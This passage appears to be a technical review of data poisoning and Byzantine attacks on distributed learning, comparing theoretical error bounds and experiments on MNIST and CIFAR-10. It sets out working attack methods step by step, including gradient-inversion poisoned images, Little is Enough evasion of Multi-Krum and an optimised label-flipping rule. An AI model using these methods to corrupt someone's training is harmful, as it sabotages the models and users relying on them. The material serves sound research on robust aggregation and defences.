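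For a robust aggregator, the corresponding error is of order ρ²ξ². The constant ρ bounds the distance between the aggregator's output and the honest mean, as a multiple of the largest distance between that mean and an honest message. Besides the trimmed mean, Peng and colleagues analysed centred clipping, which shortens any message too far from a reference point, and FABA, which repeatedly deletes the message farthest from the current average. When A is comparable to ξ, the errors have the following orders, in units of ξ² with constants omitted.

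| Rule | Order of error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02 | 9 |

The trimmed mean's bound grows without limit as δ approaches one half, and FABA's does so as δ approaches one third. The plain mean's bound holds even if most workers are poisoned, because A still limits each poisoned worker's effect.

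Peng and colleagues also proved that an algorithm cannot guarantee an error below the order of δ² min(A², ξ²) if its output does not depend on which workers are honest. Like the impossibility results for personalised learning, the proof uses two cases that the server cannot distinguish. At every setting of the weights, the honest gradients in the two cases differ by δ min(A, ξ), so the algorithm must leave an error of at least half that length in one of them. When A is no larger than about ξ, the mean achieves an error of this order.

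The omitted constants matter in small systems. With nine honest workers and one poisoned, the full expressions for ρ² are about 1.3 for the trimmed mean, 2.4 for centred clipping and 0.08 for FABA. The mean's 0.01 is still the lowest if A equals ξ, but if A were eight times ξ, the mean's figure would rise to 0.64 and FABA would have the better guarantee. All these figures are upper bounds, so the mean cannot do very badly, but a robust rule may not do worse than the mean on a particular problem.

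### Why robust rules discard honest minorities

A robust rule limits the influence of unusual messages, including those from honest workers with unusual data. Suppose ten honest workers each hold the pictures of one digit, and one pixel is lit only in pictures of a 3. An untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For the weight that links this pixel to the digit 3, the worker with the 3s sends a gradient of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the other nine send 0 because the pixel is dark in all their pictures. The mean is −0.09, so the server raises the weight and the model starts to learn that the pixel indicates a 3. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. With either of these rules, the model learns nothing from the pixel, even though all the workers are honest.

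FABA deletes a fixed number of whole messages. If it is set to delete one and there is no attacker, it deletes an honest worker's message, and that worker may hold all the examples of one digit. Centred clipping loses less because it shortens unusual messages instead of removing them.

### Ten workers, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with ten workers, one of them poisoned. They trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In one attack, the poisoned worker replaced each label b with 9 − b. In the other, it used the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. They compared the mean with the three robust rules above and with LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels. LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

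The results depended on how they divided the data:

- **Identically distributed data.** On MNIST with softmax regression, every rule came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, but the mean was visibly the worst. With the neural networks, all the rules did well, except that centred clipping lagged on CIFAR-10 under the second attack.
- **Mildly different data.** FABA and LFighter were best for softmax regression. For the small network on MNIST there was little to choose between the rules. On CIFAR-10 the mean, FABA and LFighter led, and the trimmed mean came last.
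- **One class per worker.** The mean was the most accurate rule for all three models, though it fell short of training without an attack. The trimmed mean failed on both neural networks.

This pattern fits the theory. When honest workers hold similar data, ξ is small, so a robust rule can detect the poisoned gradient, whereas poisoning can still shift the mean by up to δA. When each worker held a single class, Peng and colleagues measured ξ to be close to A. In that setting, the mean generally still outperformed the robust rules when they raised the number of poisoned workers to two or three.

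In the one-class-per-worker test, no honest worker holds the poisoned worker's digit, so even a defence that identified the poisoner perfectly would have no correctly labelled examples of that digit. Part of the lost accuracy is therefore unavoidable. The test also measures accuracy on all ten digits, whereas the error in the theorem counts only the honest workers' data.

In another test on MNIST with the small network, Peng and colleagues varied the heterogeneity and the share of the poisoned worker's labels that they flipped. The parameter β sets how evenly the classes are spread across workers, and a small β gives most of each class to a few workers. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

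| β | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

With no poison and very uneven data, the robust rules scored 3 to 14 percentage points lower than the mean did (fourth row). But the third row gives a strong reason not to use the mean on uneven data in general. At β = 0.1, flipping all of one worker's labels lowered the mean's score by 11 points, while FABA and LFighter lost nothing.

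FABA also did better against some stronger attacks than against weaker ones. At β = 0.05, its accuracy was 85.7% when the poisoned worker flipped 60% of its labels and 93.9% when it flipped 80%. This is probably because FABA always deleted one worker, and only the heavily poisoned worker stood out enough for FABA to pick it over an honest one. An attacker would therefore do more harm by flipping fewer labels. Peng and colleagues used fixed flipping rules, so their experiments do not measure what an attacker could achieve by optimising the choice of labels.

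### Whether defending against arbitrary updates is excessive

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* argues that, at least in the worst case, defences designed for arbitrary updates do not sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily, even if data poisoning is the more realistic threat. It proves that data poisoners alone can force an error of a certain order on every algorithm in a broad class, and that a known robust algorithm keeps the error to the same order even against arbitrary updates.

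The theorems assume that the losses are smooth, meaning that no gradient changes faster than L times the change in the weights. They also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition: the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient is at least 2μ times the amount by which their loss exceeds its minimum. This rules out flat places other than minima. All strongly convex losses satisfy it, and so do some non-convex ones. Heterogeneity here is ζ², a bound on the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean. With f data poisoners among n workers, the excess loss of any algorithm that works from the workers' gradients can be as large as a constant times

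(f/n) · ζ²/μ.

The matching upper bound comes from a method in which each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, and the server takes the trimmed mean. If f of the n workers send arbitrary vectors, the excess loss still eventually falls to the same order as the lower bound, provided that f/n stays below a constant smaller than one half.

The proof of the lower bound uses the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose each worker i holds a number xᵢ and has the loss ½(θ − xᵢ)², and that nine workers hold 0 and one holds 3. If the 3 is poison, the best θ for the honest workers is 0. If one of the 0s is poison, the best θ is 1/3. The server's safest answer is 1/6, which in either case puts the honest workers' average loss ½ × (1/6)² = 1/72 above its minimum. This equals the lower bound that the proof gives for μ = 2 and ζ = 1.

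The same ten numbers also show why this result is compatible with that of Peng and colleagues. The mean settles at 0.3 and does worse in the first case, with an excess loss of 0.045. The trimmed mean settles at 0 and does worse in the second, with an excess loss of about 0.056. The mean therefore has a slightly smaller worst-case loss, as long as a poisoner's number is no more extreme than an honest worker's might be. If the system lets the poisoner submit 300, the mean settles at 30, with an excess loss of 450, while the trimmed mean stays at 0. Peng and colleagues rule out such a submission by assuming a finite A comparable to ξ, whereas the 2024 upper bound has to hold even when the poisoner can make one.

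The two papers' error rates, δ² and f/n, look contradictory because the papers measure heterogeneity differently. Peng and colleagues use the largest distance of any honest worker from the mean. The 2024 theorems use an average of squared distances, so a fraction δ of the workers can lie about ζ/√δ from the mean. Setting ξ = ζ/√δ turns δ²ξ² into δζ², which is the 2024 rate apart from the factor 1/μ.

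The claim that robust methods are optimal against data poisoning holds only up to a constant factor. For one attacker among ten workers, the paper's stated constants give a lower bound of about 0.028ζ²/μ and an upper bound of about 3.8ζ²/μ, more than a hundred times larger. The worst-case harm from data poisoning could therefore be well below that from arbitrary updates and still have the same order. The theorems also cover only attackers who want to raise the overall loss, and the paper leaves targeted attacks to future work.

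Poisoners can also slow training when the honest workers' data come from one distribution (ζ = 0). When sampling noise is the main obstacle, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to (1 + f)/n. With ten poisoners among a hundred workers, training needs 11 times as many rounds as with none, up to constants. The noise makes poisoned data harder to detect, and the server needs more rounds to average the noise out. The upper bound for arbitrary updates has the same form with an extra factor of L/μ, so the speeds match only when this ratio is bounded. The paper conjectures that the extra factor is unavoidable for the general class of losses.

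A further pair of theorems compares two ways of distributing the same amount of poison. If f workers hold only poison and every other worker has b bad examples among its m, the unavoidable error is of order

(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one worker's clean data. Poisoning 10% of the workers completely therefore costs about 0.1ζ²/μ, while poisoning 10% of everybody's examples costs about 0.1σ²/μ. Contributors often differ from one another more than the examples within one contributor's dataset do, and in that case a few wholly malicious contributors are the greater danger. To attain this bound, each honest worker must also apply a trimmed mean to its own examples' gradients before sending anything.

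### Performance on new data

A model's generalisation error is how much worse it does on new examples than on its training examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) finds that arbitrary updates can increase this error more than poisoned data can.

The theory uses uniform stability, which measures how much the final models' losses on any one test point can differ between two training runs whose honest data differ in a single example. If the expected difference is never more than ε, the average gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data is at most ε. Attackers can make a model unstable by arranging for one honest example to greatly change the outcome of training.

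Boudou and colleagues analyse a robust aggregator called SMEA, which looks for the n − f gradients that agree most closely and returns their average. They assume convex, smooth losses whose gradients have length at most C, so no poisoned example can produce a gradient longer than C. The poisoners must fix their datasets before training, whereas the attackers who send arbitrary updates can watch all messages and react. After T steps of size γ, with m examples per honest worker, the instability under data poisoning is at most

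2γC²T · [f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)].

The first term is the attackers' contribution, and Boudou and colleagues constructed cases that attain its order. The second is the usual effect of changing one example. Under arbitrary updates, the attackers' term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when attackers make up at least a third of the workers.

Both constructions work with three workers, one of them an attacker, in which case SMEA averages the two gradients closest to each other. For example, with C = 1 and m = 10, if two honest workers send 0 and −1 and a data poisoner sends 0.95, SMEA averages 0 and 0.95 and returns 0.475. If changing one of the first worker's ten examples moves that worker's gradient to −0.1, SMEA instead averages −0.1 and −1 and returns −0.55, so changing one of the honest workers' twenty examples reverses the direction of training.

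An attacker who can send any update can widen this swing. Suppose the honest workers send 1 and −1 and the attacker sends 2. SMEA averages 1 and 2 for a step of 1.5, which is longer than any honest gradient. If one changed example lowers the first worker's gradient to 0.9, the attacker notices and sends −2 instead, and SMEA returns −1.5. The two runs then move apart by 3 per step, compared with about 1 in the poisoning example.

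In this comparison, the arbitrary attacker can both send longer gradients than the poisoners and react from round to round. The gradient length appears to matter more for the rates. Even if poisoners could change their data every round, each would still contribute a gradient no longer than C, and the same proof would hold with the term f/(n − f) at most doubled.

To turn instability into generalisation error, Boudou and colleagues built a problem, with one example per worker, in which the two are exactly proportional. There, some arbitrary-update attack has a generalisation error that exceeds the worst data poisoning by a factor of order

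(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)).

This expression is 2 when a third of the workers are attackers, 2.1 at 40% and 5.2 at 49%, and it grows without limit only as the share approaches half. In the range where the theorem applies, the separation is therefore modest unless nearly half the workers are attackers. For shares below that range there is no strong lower bound, and it remains open whether the gap is more than a constant factor. In simulations of the constructed problem with 15 workers, arbitrary updates did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. Boudou and colleagues cite several earlier experiments with the same tendency. Their theorem offers an explanation, but a worst case in one dimension is weak evidence about why neural networks behaved as they did.

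### How the three results fit together

A model's excess loss on new data is at most the sum of its excess loss in training and its generalisation error. The three papers bound different parts of this sum and allow the data attacker different amounts of influence.

| Work | What it bounds | Limit on poisoned data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Squared gradient of the honest training loss | Gradients stay within A of the honest average | The mean has the best possible order if A is no larger than about ξ |
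| *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* | Excess loss on the honest workers' data distributions | None | A robust rule has the best possible order against both attackers |
| Boudou and colleagues | Gap between loss on training data and on new data | Gradients have length at most C, and the data are fixed in advance | Arbitrary updates are worse when at least a third of workers are attackers |

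The second row needs a qualification because the main 2024 theorems assume that each honest worker draws a fresh example from its distribution in every round. With an unlimited supply of examples, the excess loss already measures performance on new data, and there is no finite training set to overfit. Boudou and colleagues point out that workers usually collect their data once and reuse them, and the generalisation gap arises only then. If the distribution is instead uniform over a fixed dataset, the 2024 result applies to training error.

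Because of this gap, Boudou and colleagues suggest that contributors could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Each contributor would prove that its inputs lie in the permitted range and that its updates follow from a dataset it committed to earlier. This would prevent attackers from sending arbitrary updates but not from poisoning their data, so Boudou and colleagues recommend combining the proof with a robust aggregator. For softmax regression, the proof would also guarantee a finite A, and the operator could then reasonably consider the plain mean if honest contributors' data differ greatly.

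## Experiments: the same attack sent as gradients and as images

The equivalence theorem does not cover whole neural networks, and Boudou and colleagues proved their separation for a problem with a single weight. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much harm data alone can do to an ordinary network. For years, researchers repeatedly used arbitrary updates to reduce networks to random guessing, while poisoned data usually lowered accuracy only a little. Liu, Backes and Zhang claimed in 2023 to have made networks unusable with data alone, but Bouaziz and colleagues point out that this attack required poisoning at least 80% of the training set and still did less damage than gradient attacks.

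### Why earlier comparisons were unfair

Most of this work let gradient attackers act in every round but let data poisoners act only once, before training, so the poison had to work on weights the poisoners had never seen.

The experiments also used weaker attacks for data poisoning than for arbitrary updates. Boudou and colleagues list five earlier papers in which arbitrary updates reduced test accuracy more than poisoned data did. All five tested data poisoning with label flipping, sometimes alongside other simple attacks. For arbitrary updates they used stronger methods, including Little is Enough, which was designed to get past robust aggregators. An attacker who can only flip labels has the fewest reachable gradients of all, so these experiments are poor evidence about what well-crafted images could do. Boudou and colleagues note that the gap might reflect a real difference in power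 or only the weakness of the data attacks that people had tried.

Bouaziz and colleagues expected much of the gap to disappear once both attackers could act equally often. Their study, whose final version appeared in December 2025, ran the same attacks on the same networks, both as gradients and as images.

### One design for both attackers

The two attackers in these experiments differ only in that one submits gradients and the other submits labelled pictures. Both see the current weights and know the aggregator and the update rule. They cannot see the honest batch, so they estimate its gradients from a separate sample of similar pictures, called the auxiliary dataset.

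In every round, each attacker may compute a new attack and add poison to the batch, up to a fixed contamination level α. Bouaziz and colleagues tried levels from 1% to 48%.

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The researchers ran each setting four times, with different initial weights, different starting points for the poison and a different division of the data. They fixed the step size at the value that worked best without an attack, so the operator here does not reduce it when training goes badly.

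### Turning a harmful gradient into a picture

In a preliminary experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues illustrated the idea on a problem small enough to try every option. Each example is a point in a square, given by two numbers between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 if exactly one of the numbers is above 0.5. They trained a small network on 1,000 such points. Then, for each point on a grid, they gave the point the wrong label, added as many copies of it as the contamination level allowed, and trained the network for one more step. At 10% contamination, the most harmful point brought the network close to random guessing in that one step. At 0.5%, this took several steps.

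A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values instead of two, so an attacker cannot try them all. The researchers borrowed a search method called gradient inversion from attacks on privacy. In federated learning, an eavesdropper who obtains a worker's gradient can try to reconstruct the private picture behind it, by adjusting a trial picture until its gradient resembles the stolen one. A poisoner can run the same search with a gradient that no honest worker ever computed:

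1. Compute the gradients of the auxiliary pictures at the current weights.
2. Use them to work out a gradient that would harm the model.
3. Take some trial pictures and measure how far their gradients are from achieving the same effect.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce the difference, clip any value that leaves the permitted range, and repeat.
5. Submit the resulting pictures with their labels.

The eavesdropper knows that a matching picture exists, because someone's real data produced the gradient. The poisoner's target gradient may have no matching picture, because a picture has far fewer values to adjust than the network has weights. The poisoner can combine several pictures, since only their average gradient has to match, but would need about 520 in one round to have as many adjustable values as weights. Even then, the pictures could not produce most vectors, because pictures with bounded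 pixels produce bounded gradients.

A rough gradient match is often enough for attackers, and earlier work gave some reason to expect that they could achieve one. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping (2020) matched gradient directions to craft poison before training that would make a model misclassify one chosen picture. For attacks on overall accuracy, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) argued that the poisoned gradients should point against the clean ones and be unusually long. Both direction and length matter in the attacks that Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi chose.

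### The three attacks

In the gradient ascent attack, the attacker tries to make the average of all gradients in the batch point in the opposite direction to the honest average, so that the server's update increases the loss. In the orthogonal gradient attack, the attacker tries to make the batch average perpendicular to the honest one, so that training stalls.

Both attacks need a lot of force when the contamination level is low. If g is the average honest gradient and p the average poisoned one, the server's mean is

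(1 − α)g + αp.

To stall training, the part of p that points against g must be (1 − α)/α times as long as g, and to reverse training it must be longer still. This ratio is 99 at 1% contamination, 9 at 10% and 4 at 20%. An attacker who sends gradients can scale a vector to the required length, but a data poisoner has to find images whose gradients are that long and point the right way. It helps the data poisoner that honest gradients partly cancel when the server averages them, so a typical single gradient is longer than g.

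A poisoner who can't produce the exact gradient an attack calls for can still do some harm. At 10% contamination, poison that points against g and is four times as long leaves a mean of 0.9g − 0.4g = 0.5g, which halves the step. For this reason, the image versions of these two attacks adjust the pixels to bring the angle between the server's mean and the honest mean as close as possible to the desired angle, rather than searching for one exact vector.

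Little is Enough works differently. Baruch and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and it is the ALIE attack that Shome and Eiers used against federated learning. Every malicious worker sends

p = g − zσ,

where σ lists the standard deviation of the honest gradients in each entry and z sets the size of the shift. No entry of σ is negative, so the attack lowers every entry of the gradient. Since the server moves the weights against the gradient, the poison pushes all of them upwards, round after round, whether or not this suits the data.

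The attack can get past Multi-Krum because the poison sits near the middle of the honest gradients. Suppose the honest gradients vary independently around g, and let S be the sum of the squared standard deviations. The average squared distance is then 2S between two honest gradients and (1 + z²)S between an honest gradient and the poison. If z is below 1, the poison is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another. The poisoned vectors are also identical, so the distance between them is zero. Multi-Krum selects for vectors with close neighbours, so it tends to keep the poison.

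In Bouaziz and colleagues' version, the attacker picks the z that moves the aggregator's output furthest. Against Multi-Krum, too large a shift would get the poison discarded. Against the plain mean, the output moves by αzσ, so the attacker picks the largest z the search allows, and the attack's name is misleading. An attacker imitating such a target with images will look for gradients that reach as far as possible in the direction of −σ.

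### Results under plain averaging

When the attackers sent gradients, all three attacks succeeded completely at every contamination level from 1% up. The best validation accuracy, meaning the network's highest accuracy on held-out pictures at any point in training, was between 9.8% and 10.3%. This is chance level, so the network never learned anything. The result was the same whether the server used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, a common alternative that rescales each step.

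The attacks were less reliable when sent as images. With SGD and 1% contamination, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most, which fits the ratio of 99 they would have needed. Little is Enough did severe damage, even though every poisoned image had ordinary pixel values. In three of its four runs, training diverged, meaning it became unstable instead of settling. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first attack to reduce a neural network to chance performance by poisoning a minority of the data.

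At higher levels of contamination, accuracy rose more slowly or collapsed sooner, but the image version of gradient ascent still only slowed the convolutional network's training and didn't reduce its accuracy to chance. The claim that a 1% share of poisoned pictures can match arbitrary updates therefore rests on three of four runs, all with one attack, one small network and one update rule. Those three runs prove that such pictures exist, but the failures are much weaker evidence because the search may have missed pictures that would have worked.

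Malicious gradients kept the network's accuracy at chance throughout training, whereas with malicious pictures the network learned for a while and then collapsed. In the second case, an operator could use early stopping, which means saving the weights at regular intervals and keeping the best set. Bouaziz and colleagues found that this limits the damage, but Little is Enough still caused a significant loss at 1% contamination when they tested the weights with the best validation accuracy. Early stopping also requires held-out pictures that the attacker has not poisoned.

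### Results with Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum protected the network well against two of the three attacks. In these tests it compared the gradients of individual examples and discarded slightly more than a tenth of them in each round, a setting meant for up to 10% contamination. The table shows, in per cent, the best accuracy when the attackers sent gradients and the share of poisoned images that Multi-Krum kept when they sent images.

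| Attack | Measure | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Accuracy, sent as gradients | 65.1 | 63.2 | 33.7 | 10.1 |
| Gradient ascent | Poisoned pictures kept | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 91 |
| Orthogonal gradient | Accuracy, sent as gradients | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 10.0 |
| Orthogonal gradient | Poisoned pictures kept | 0 | 0.03 | 18 | 85 |
| Little is Enough | Accuracy, sent as gradients | 41.7 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
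| Little is Enough | Poisoned pictures kept | 92 | 91 | 97 | 87 |

At 5% contamination, Multi-Krum removed nearly all the images crafted for gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack. To reverse the mean gradient, these images have to produce large gradients that point the wrong way, which are easy to tell apart from honest ones. At 20%, the defence was outside its working range. Even if it had discarded only poison, it would have had to keep almost half of the poisoned images.

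At 10% contamination, Multi-Krum kept 97% of the pictures crafted for Little is Enough but just under 90% of all the examples, so it discarded honest pictures more often than poisoned ones. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the poison lies closer to the honest gradients than the honest gradients lie to one another. It also shows that real pictures can imitate the target gradient well enough to get past Multi-Krum as it does.

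Bouaziz and colleagues found that attacks whose updates often got past the filter did not always succeed. The more closely a poisoned gradient resembles an honest one, the less it moves the average. At 5% contamination, however, pictures made with the Little is Enough attack got past Multi-Krum and drastically reduced accuracy. Overall, the researchers concluded that Multi-Krum made the network more robust but slightly less accurate.

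To use this defence, an operator who accepts only data would have to compute a separate gradient for each example, because Multi-Krum compares individual gradients. Training software normally needs only the average gradient of a batch. The extra memory is manageable for a network with 1.6 million weights, but it grows with the size of the model.

### Adam and the vision transformer

Adam divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's usual size, so if all the gradients became a hundred times longer and stayed that way, the steps would end up about as long as before. This scaling gives little protection against arbitrary updates, because an attacker who controls the direction of the mean does not need long steps. It helps more against attacks sent as images, which did the most damage under SGD by making training diverge.

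None of the picture attacks made the convolutional network collapse under Adam, but they did delay its training. The table gives the epoch in which the network reached its best validation accuracy, with that accuracy in brackets.

| Contamination | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) | 4 (67.1%) |
| 1% | 5 (66.4%) | 5 (66.4%) | 6 (66.3%) |
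| 5% | 7 (66.5%) | 7 (65.3%) | 7 (66.3%) |
| 10% | 19 (63.6%) | 14 (63.9%) | 10 (65.7%) |
| 20% | 34 (61.2%) | 17 (62.5%) | 22 (62.1%) |

At 20% contamination, Little is Enough delayed the network's peak accuracy from epoch 4 to epoch 22 and lowered it by five percentage points. Gradient ascent delayed the peak to epoch 34, so an operator would have needed more than eight times as much computation to get a worse model. At 1% contamination, the attacks added one or two epochs and lowered peak accuracy by less than one point. For this network, the choice of update rule determined whether the same level of contamination caused a collapse or only minor harm.

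Adam did not protect every network. Bouaziz and colleagues repeated the image attacks on a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, and trained it with Adam, as is usual for transformers. Little is Enough, the most damaging attack on the convolutional network, only slowed the transformer's training. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack, which had failed to make the convolutional network collapse, reduced the transformer's accuracy to chance once the contamination was high enough.

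The transformer was harder to attack overall and required more poison. But the reversal shows that results from one pairing of attack and network may not hold for others. A defender who had tested the transformer only against Little is Enough would have thought it safe from collapse. The results also come from small models. The convolutional network reached only about 67% accuracy without an attack, far below what larger networks achieve on CIFAR-10. The researchers say they didn't test larger models and datasets because searching for poison was too demanding.

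### Restricting the permitted pictures

The feasible set is the one part of the attacker's power that an operator of a data-only system controls directly. Bouaziz and colleagues ran Little is Enough against SGD and the plain mean with three feasible sets:

- **Any numbers.** Pixels may take any value at all, even ones that no image file could hold.
- **Valid images.** Every pixel value must lie between 0 and 255, as in the main tests.
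- **Near-copies.** The picture must also stay very close to a real one from the auxiliary dataset.

The attack became less effective with each restriction, as the logistic regression example suggested it would. Every test used the same attack and network, so the differences come from the images the attacker was allowed to submit.

A near-copy can differ from the original picture by at most 32/255 in total, summed over all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change 32 of the 3,072 values by one brightness level, which nobody would notice. A poisoned example of this kind is practically a real picture with a label chosen by the attacker, so most of the attacker's remaining power comes from choosing the picture and the label.

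Such a limit would be hard to enforce in practice. A server can check that pixel values lie between 0 and 255, but it cannot check that a new picture is close to a real one unless it already has the real one. The limit is more useful for studying attackers who want to avoid attention. The pictures in the main tests were valid image files, but nothing in the search required them to look like photographs, and a person checking the dataset might well have removed them. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that future work look for poison that resembles legitimate pictures closely enough to fool human reviewers.

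### How much access the attacker had

The matched design makes the comparison fair by giving the data poisoner the privileges of a gradient attacker, which few contributors to a dataset have. Someone who uploads pictures to a website cannot see the weights of the model a company later trains on them, or replace the pictures after every training step. The final version of the study calls its own threat model "impractical" for now.

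Because the attacker can add new pictures in every round, it also supplies more poisoned pictures than the contamination level suggests. At 1%, it adds one new poisoned picture for every 99 honest ones, so a full run of 50 epochs uses about half as many poisoned pictures (50/99) as there are honest pictures in the training set. A run that diverges early uses fewer. An attacker who poisons 1% of a fixed dataset supplies one fiftieth as many as in the full run, and the server reuses each of them in every epoch, long after the weights it was designed for have changed.

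Bouaziz and colleagues argue that attackers might control more than a fraction of a per cent of the data, citing estimates that bots made up 5% to 15% of Twitter's users. These estimates are weak support for any particular level, because they count accounts rather than data points and most bots aren't meant to poison models. They do make 1% seem less far-fetched for an open platform, provided the attacker can also meet the other conditions.

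The need for an auxiliary dataset seems to be a minor obstacle, since an early version of the study reports that the size of this dataset mattered little beyond a certain point. In all the tests, though, it came from the same source as the training data. An attacker without access to the weights might train a substitute model and craft poison for that. The researchers list this as future work, along with attackers who have different auxiliary data or can act only a limited number of times. Each of these changes would probably weaken the attack, but the experiments don't show by how much.

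The attacker in these tests most closely resembles a federated learning participant who cannot tamper with the training software but receives new weights in many rounds and can change the local data each time. The results for Little is Enough are a reason for concern if the operator relies on the software to prevent attacks, because the software would correctly compute the gradients of malicious images.

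The follow-up by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, which shares an author with the matched comparison, kept the most demanding assumption, that the attacker creates a new attack in every round. Boudou and colleagues argue from their theorem that the gap seen in experiments cannot be due only to weak data attacks. The matched comparison is compatible with that view. In it, data alone could make some networks collapse completely, while arbitrary updates did so every time under plain averaging.

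## Experiments: attackers who can only change labels

Some contributors, such as paid annotators, can choose labels but cannot submit pictures of their own. An employee of a data supplier, or an intruder who has broken into an annotation tool, may also be able to edit the labels but not the files. In a study first released in February 2025 and revised in 2026, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi asked whether such an attacker can ruin a model's overall accuracy.

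Researchers already knew that the choice of labels matters. Goldblum and colleagues report that in 2011, Biggio and others flipped labels both at random and by design, and that the designed flips harmed support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, even after robust training. According to El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, later label-only attacks usually needed control of at least 85% of the labels, or a validation set and many extra classifiers, which take too long to train while the main model is learning. They report that controlling 5% of the labels can be enough to lower accuracy or make training unstable.

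### Choosing which labels to flip

The attacker handles a share k of the batch. In each round, it reads the weights and all the gradients, then flips at most a fraction b of the labels in its share.

Ideally, the attacker would maximise the model's loss at the end of training, but that would require planning for every later round at once, so El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use a goal for a single round. If h is the batch's gradient with correct labels and g is its gradient after the flips, the attacker tries to minimise the inner product ⟨h, g⟩, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A small step of size γ against g lowers the honest loss by about γ⟨h, g⟩, so halving the inner product halves the progress, and a negative one makes the model worse.

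In softmax regression, the gradient for an example with features x has one row per class. The row for class c is (p_c − 1)x if c is the label and p_c·x if it is not, where p_c is the model's probability for c. Changing the label from y to c therefore adds x to row y and subtracts x from row c, whatever the probabilities are. In a batch of N examples, this lowers the inner product by

(⟨h_c, x⟩ − ⟨h_y, x⟩) / N,

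where h_c and h_y are the rows of the honest gradient for the two classes. The attack follows directly:

1. For each controlled example, compute the score ⟨h_c, x⟩ for every class c.
2. Find the class with the highest score and subtract the score of the true label. The difference is the gain from flipping this example.
3. Flip the examples with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out.

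This is the best choice for the round. The mean is a sum over examples, so each flip lowers the inner product by the same amount regardless of the attacker's other flips. Only the budget links the examples, so swapping a chosen flip for a rejected one cannot increase the total gain. The same proof works for an attacker who wants to steer the weights towards a chosen target, with h replaced by the direction to that target, but the experiments cover only attacks on overall accuracy.

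The proof does not show that the attack is optimal over a whole training run. The flips that do the most harm at one step may lead to weights at which later flips do less, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the search for the best overall sequence to future work. The proof also fails for the median and the trimmed mean, because the effects of separate flips are no longer additive. For neural networks, the researchers apply the rule to the last layer and treat the previous layer's outputs as the features. This ignores how a changed label affects the gradients of the earlier layers.

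### Three examples and one flip

Suppose a batch contains ten examples with two features each, and there are three classes, A, B and C. The rows of the honest gradient are h_A = (−0.2, 0.1), h_B = (0.05, −0.15) and h_C = (0.15, 0.05). The attacker handles three of the ten examples (k = 30%) and may flip the label of one of those three (b = 1/3), so it can change 10% of the batch's labels (kb = 10%).

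| Features | True label | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Best change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | A to C | 0.35 |
| (0, 1) | B | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 | B to A | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | C | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.13 | None | 0 |

Without any flips, the inner product is the squared length of h, which is 0.10. Relabelling the example in the top row as C lowers it by 0.35/10 to 0.065, so the step makes about 35% less progress. A random flip among the six possible would lower it by only 0.011 on average. Two of the six, the ones that relabel the bottom example, would help training.

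If the attacker could flip all three labels, it would flip only the top two, which would bring the inner product down to 0.04. The extra budget would not help without more examples to choose from.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on both datasets for 200 epochs with SGD. They scaled every image vector to length one and gave all workers data from the same distribution. For comparison, a second attacker flipped the same number of labels but picked the examples and the new labels at random. Each result is an average of six runs.

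The optimised flips generally lowered accuracy more than the random ones, both on softmax regression, for which the researchers had derived the rule, and on the two-layer network. Flipping even a small fraction of the labels in a batch measurably lowered accuracy, and flipping more lowered it further.

Random flips are therefore a weak test of a defence, although researchers still use them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for example, includes a label-flipping attack that picks the new classes at random.

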